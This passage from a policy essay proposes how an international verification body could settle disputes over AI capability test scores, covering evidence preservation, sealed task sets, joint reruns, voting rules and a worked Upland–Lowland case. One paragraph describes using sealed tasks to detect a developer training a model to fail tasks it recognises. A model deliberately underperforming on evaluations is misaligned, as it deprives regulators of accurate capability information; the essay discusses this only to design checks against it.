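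*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends that regulators accept "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company cannot pass by withholding information. The agreement would then have to say which side loses a dispute when the evidence is insufficient. Always ruling against the developer would let the inspectorate win even if it kept poor records, while always ruling against the inspectorate would reward the developer for deleting logs. It would be fairer to rule against whichever side failed to keep or hand over the missing evidence.

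### What both sides must preserve

The parties should preserve the following for every official test:

- the model's weights, exact version, numerical precision and safeguards
- the harness, with its tools, prompts, limits and effort setting
- a copy of the computer environment in which the test ran
- the full log of the model's answers and actions
- the scoring rules, including the version of any AI model that marked the results
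- a reserve of test items that nobody has used

The duty to preserve the tested model should start when a party runs the test. If it started only when someone complained, a routine update might already have deleted the only copy.

Each side should also give the body a cryptographic hash of every file. A hash is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. The hash reveals tampering, like the seal on an OPCW sample, without disclosing what is in the file.

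The unused tasks serve the same purpose as the third part of a food sample. The test makers could write 2,400 tasks and divide them at random into three sets of 800. Both parties would use the first set, and the body would keep the other two sealed. If the model did much better on the first set than on a sealed one, it might have seen the first set's tasks in training. If it did much worse, the developer might have trained it to fail tasks it recognised. The referee would have to allow for one set being slightly harder than another by chance.

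A developer may replace its model before the body rules. The referee can still test the preserved copy, but the states need to know whether the ruling covers the new version. The draft AI treaty suggests a partial answer. Its technical body would approve in advance a set of small changes a developer could make to the training procedure during a run.

A release agreement could include a similar list, so that a finding would also apply to later versions that differed only in the listed ways. After a larger change, the developer would have to retest the model with the method the body approved. A ruling on method would therefore remain useful after the disputed model was gone, just as the 1988 joint experiment helped seismologists reassess older Soviet tests.

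### Protecting weights and secret tasks

To rerun the test, the referee needs the developer's model and the inspectorate's secret tasks on the same computer. The developer may fear that someone will steal the weights, which would give the thief the whole model. The inspectorate may fear that the developer will copy the tasks and train its next model on them.

The draft AI treaty would let inspectors examine training data and code under supervision, with a log of who had access. The inspectors could not remove any data or storage devices from the site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace verification technology that is not yet feasible.

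A rerun could follow the same approach. Both sides would inspect computers at the developer's site that had no outside connection, and the developer would then load the model onto them. The referee would bring the tasks, and both sides would watch staff erase the computers afterwards. The procedure would need to be as detailed as New START's rules on radiation detectors, which cover even what happens if a seal breaks in transit.

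The logs are harder to protect because they contain the tasks. Each side could name outside experts who would see the complete logs but could not share them with that side's staff. The staff would see only the tasks on which the results differed, and the test makers would then stop using those tasks. If the results differed on 120 of 800 tasks, the test would lose 15% of its tasks to one dispute.

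Referees' reports may also contain trade secrets. Under the test ban treaty published by the CTBTO, an inspected state can identify information in a draft report that is unrelated to the inspection and should not leave the Technical Secretariat. A developer could have the same right for details of its software, provided it could not use this right to hide the score.

### Using the model during the dispute

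A developer that can keep selling its model during a dispute benefits from delay, but if it has to stop, the accuser benefits, and a government could use a weak complaint to hold back a foreign competitor. The draft AI treaty would let its technical body pause a training run over worrying capabilities until it considered the run safe to continue. An open-ended pause may be reasonable when monitoring has revealed a serious danger, but it is a heavy penalty for one disputed score.

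The restrictions could instead depend on what the developer can undo. A company can quickly switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. During a dispute, existing customers could keep using the model with its safeguards on, while the developer would have to wait before adding customers or publishing the weights. The wait would end on a fixed date unless the developer had delayed the dispute process.

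The agreement also needs protection against too many complaints. Under the *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996), no state has to accept two inspections at once. If a similar limit applied to each developer, and governments had to bring related complaints together, several governments could not keep a model frozen by filing one complaint after another.

### Silence or a vote

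The exchange of logs, the joint rerun and the referee's test should follow the OPCW's red-light rule and go ahead unless a large majority of members votes to stop them. This would still let members block a frivolous case. *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* also says the OPCW Executive Council's deliberations must not delay an inspection.

A judgement that a state broke the agreement should need votes in favour, so that a state does not lose its case just because other governments abstained or stayed away. This green-light rule makes such a judgement harder to reach, but the referee will already have published its finding, and governments can act on that without a formal vote.

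Powerful states may refuse to join such an agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws partly on 18 expert interviews, says that states might not limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same, because limiting it alone could put them at a strategic disadvantage. It adds that extreme shared risks can still lead rivals to cooperate, as they have in arms control.

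Automatic steps could make cooperation more attractive, since each state would know that its rivals could not block tests of their own models. But a state far ahead in AI might feel it was revealing more than it learned. It could also leave or obstruct the body later. Russia stopped attending New START's commission, and the United States blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals tribunal.

No voting rule can prevent this, but a less ambitious body might meet less resistance. It could start by publishing findings and leaving compliance to negotiation. OPCW laboratories have produced useful findings even when governments could not agree on who was to blame.

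### A worked dispute

The following case, including its figures and calendar, is the author's illustration and does not come from any existing agreement.

A developer in Upland tests its model on 800 break-in tasks. The model completes 368 of them, or 46%, which is below the 50% limit, and the developer starts selling it. Lowland's inspectorate then runs the same model on the same tasks and counts 440 passes, or 55%.

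The agreement allows two scores to differ by up to 3 points. A model counts as above the limit only if the whole margin of error around its score lies above 50%. Neither Upland nor Lowland can vote in the dispute, which leaves 18 voting members.

| Day | Step | What is needed to proceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lowland complains; both sides confirm the hashes of their files; the freeze begins | Lowland's request |
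| 3 | Upland replies | Nothing |
| 10 | The two sides finish exchanging logs and harness code | Nothing |
| 20 | The joint rerun ends | Nothing; 14 of the 18 members can stop it |
| 24 | The body appoints a referee from its list | Nothing; 14 of the 18 members can stop it |
| 45 | The referee sends both sides a draft | Nothing |
| 50 | The referee publishes its finding, with both sides' comments | Nothing |
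| 64 | The members vote on compliance, and the freeze ends | 12 votes to find a breach |

The whole process takes just over nine weeks. That is much longer than the test ban treaty allows for a vote on an inspection, but less than a quarter of the time WTO panels have needed in most disputes where they consulted scientific experts. The three weeks for the referee's test are the hardest to shorten.

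**Clarification.** The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a state to supply information and explain how that information resolves the matter. Upland must do the same, so repeating that the score is 46% is not enough. It sends the test settings and says that, with a margin of 3.5 points, the true rate is between 42.5% and 49.5%. Lowland's margin gives a range of 51.5% to 58.5%. The ranges don't overlap, and both sides accept that chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

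The two sides exchange logs, which show different results on 120 tasks. The model passed 96 of these only in Lowland's run and 24 only in the developer's. Experts find that Lowland's scoring program had accepted incomplete answers on eight of the 96. Lowland corrects its total to 432 passes, or 54%. The gap is now 8 percentage points, still more than the tolerance, so the joint rerun goes ahead automatically.

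**Joint rerun.** Each team runs the preserved model with both harnesses:

| | Developer's harness | Inspectorate's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's team | 46% | 54% |
| Inspectorate's team | 47% | 54% |

The score changes by 7 or 8 points with the harness and hardly at all with the team. This rules out careless testing by either team but does not show which harness is right, so the case goes to the referee.

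### First ending: the harness explains the gap

In this version, the agreement requires tests to give the model at least the same memory features as the product on sale. The logs show that the developer's harness deleted the oldest messages during long tasks, while its commercial product summarises them. The referee changes only this setting in the developer's harness, and the score rises from 46% to 53%.

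The referee then tests the model on a sealed set of 800 tasks, with several runs on different days. The model averages 54%, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, so its true rate is probably between 50.5% and 57.5%, a range entirely above the limit. The referee reports that the model exceeds 50% under the agreed conditions, but does not say whether Upland broke the agreement.

Upland accepts the score but denies a violation. It says the developer added safeguards before release, as the agreement requires for a model above the limit. This dispute resembles the one over the drought clause in the river treaty. Another test of the model's abilities would not settle it, so the members have to judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

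Suppose nine members vote that Upland broke the agreement. A judgement against Upland needs 12 votes, so there isn't one. But because of the referee's finding, the developer can no longer treat the model as below the limit, and it has to keep safeguards it could otherwise have removed.

### Second ending: the parties disagree about what to measure

Suppose the agreement requires only that a test reflect "realistic use". The developer builds a harness that copies its ordinary product. Lowland adds free hacking tools from the internet to its own harness, because it is worried about skilled criminals, who would use them.

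On the sealed tasks, the referee measures a score of 45% with the developer's harness and 54% with Lowland's. Neither side disputes the figures any more. The referee publishes both scores with their test conditions and says it can't choose between them. The expert panel concludes that both harnesses are technically sound and that each fits a reasonable meaning of "realistic use".

The members could choose by vote, but they would be setting a rule after learning which developer it would hurt. It would be fairer for the delegations to agree on a harness for future tests and make a temporary arrangement for this model, such as allowing sales with stronger safeguards for six months. Upland might accept this to avoid a long dispute with an important market.

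Even a new harness might need a formal amendment if the delegations, like New START's commission, could not change substantive rights or obligations. The choice of harness determines here whether the developer can sell the model without extra safeguards, even though it looks like a technical matter. Upland could therefore reasonably argue that changing the harness needs the same approval as the original agreement.

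The drafters could have avoided some of this trouble with a default rule that, when the text does not specify a harness, the higher score counts if the referee can reproduce it. This rule suits a limit meant to prevent dangerous uses, because criminals will choose the tools that work best. But an inspectorate could keep adding tools until almost any model failed, so the rule would need a fixed budget for each task and a list of permitted tools that the states had agreed on before the test.

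Without a default rule or a compromise, Lowland could still ask for a vote on day 64, but it would probably struggle to win 12 votes under such vague wording. The freeze would end, and the developer could sell the model freely in Upland. Lowland could ban it at home, and Upland could then challenge the ban at the WTO.
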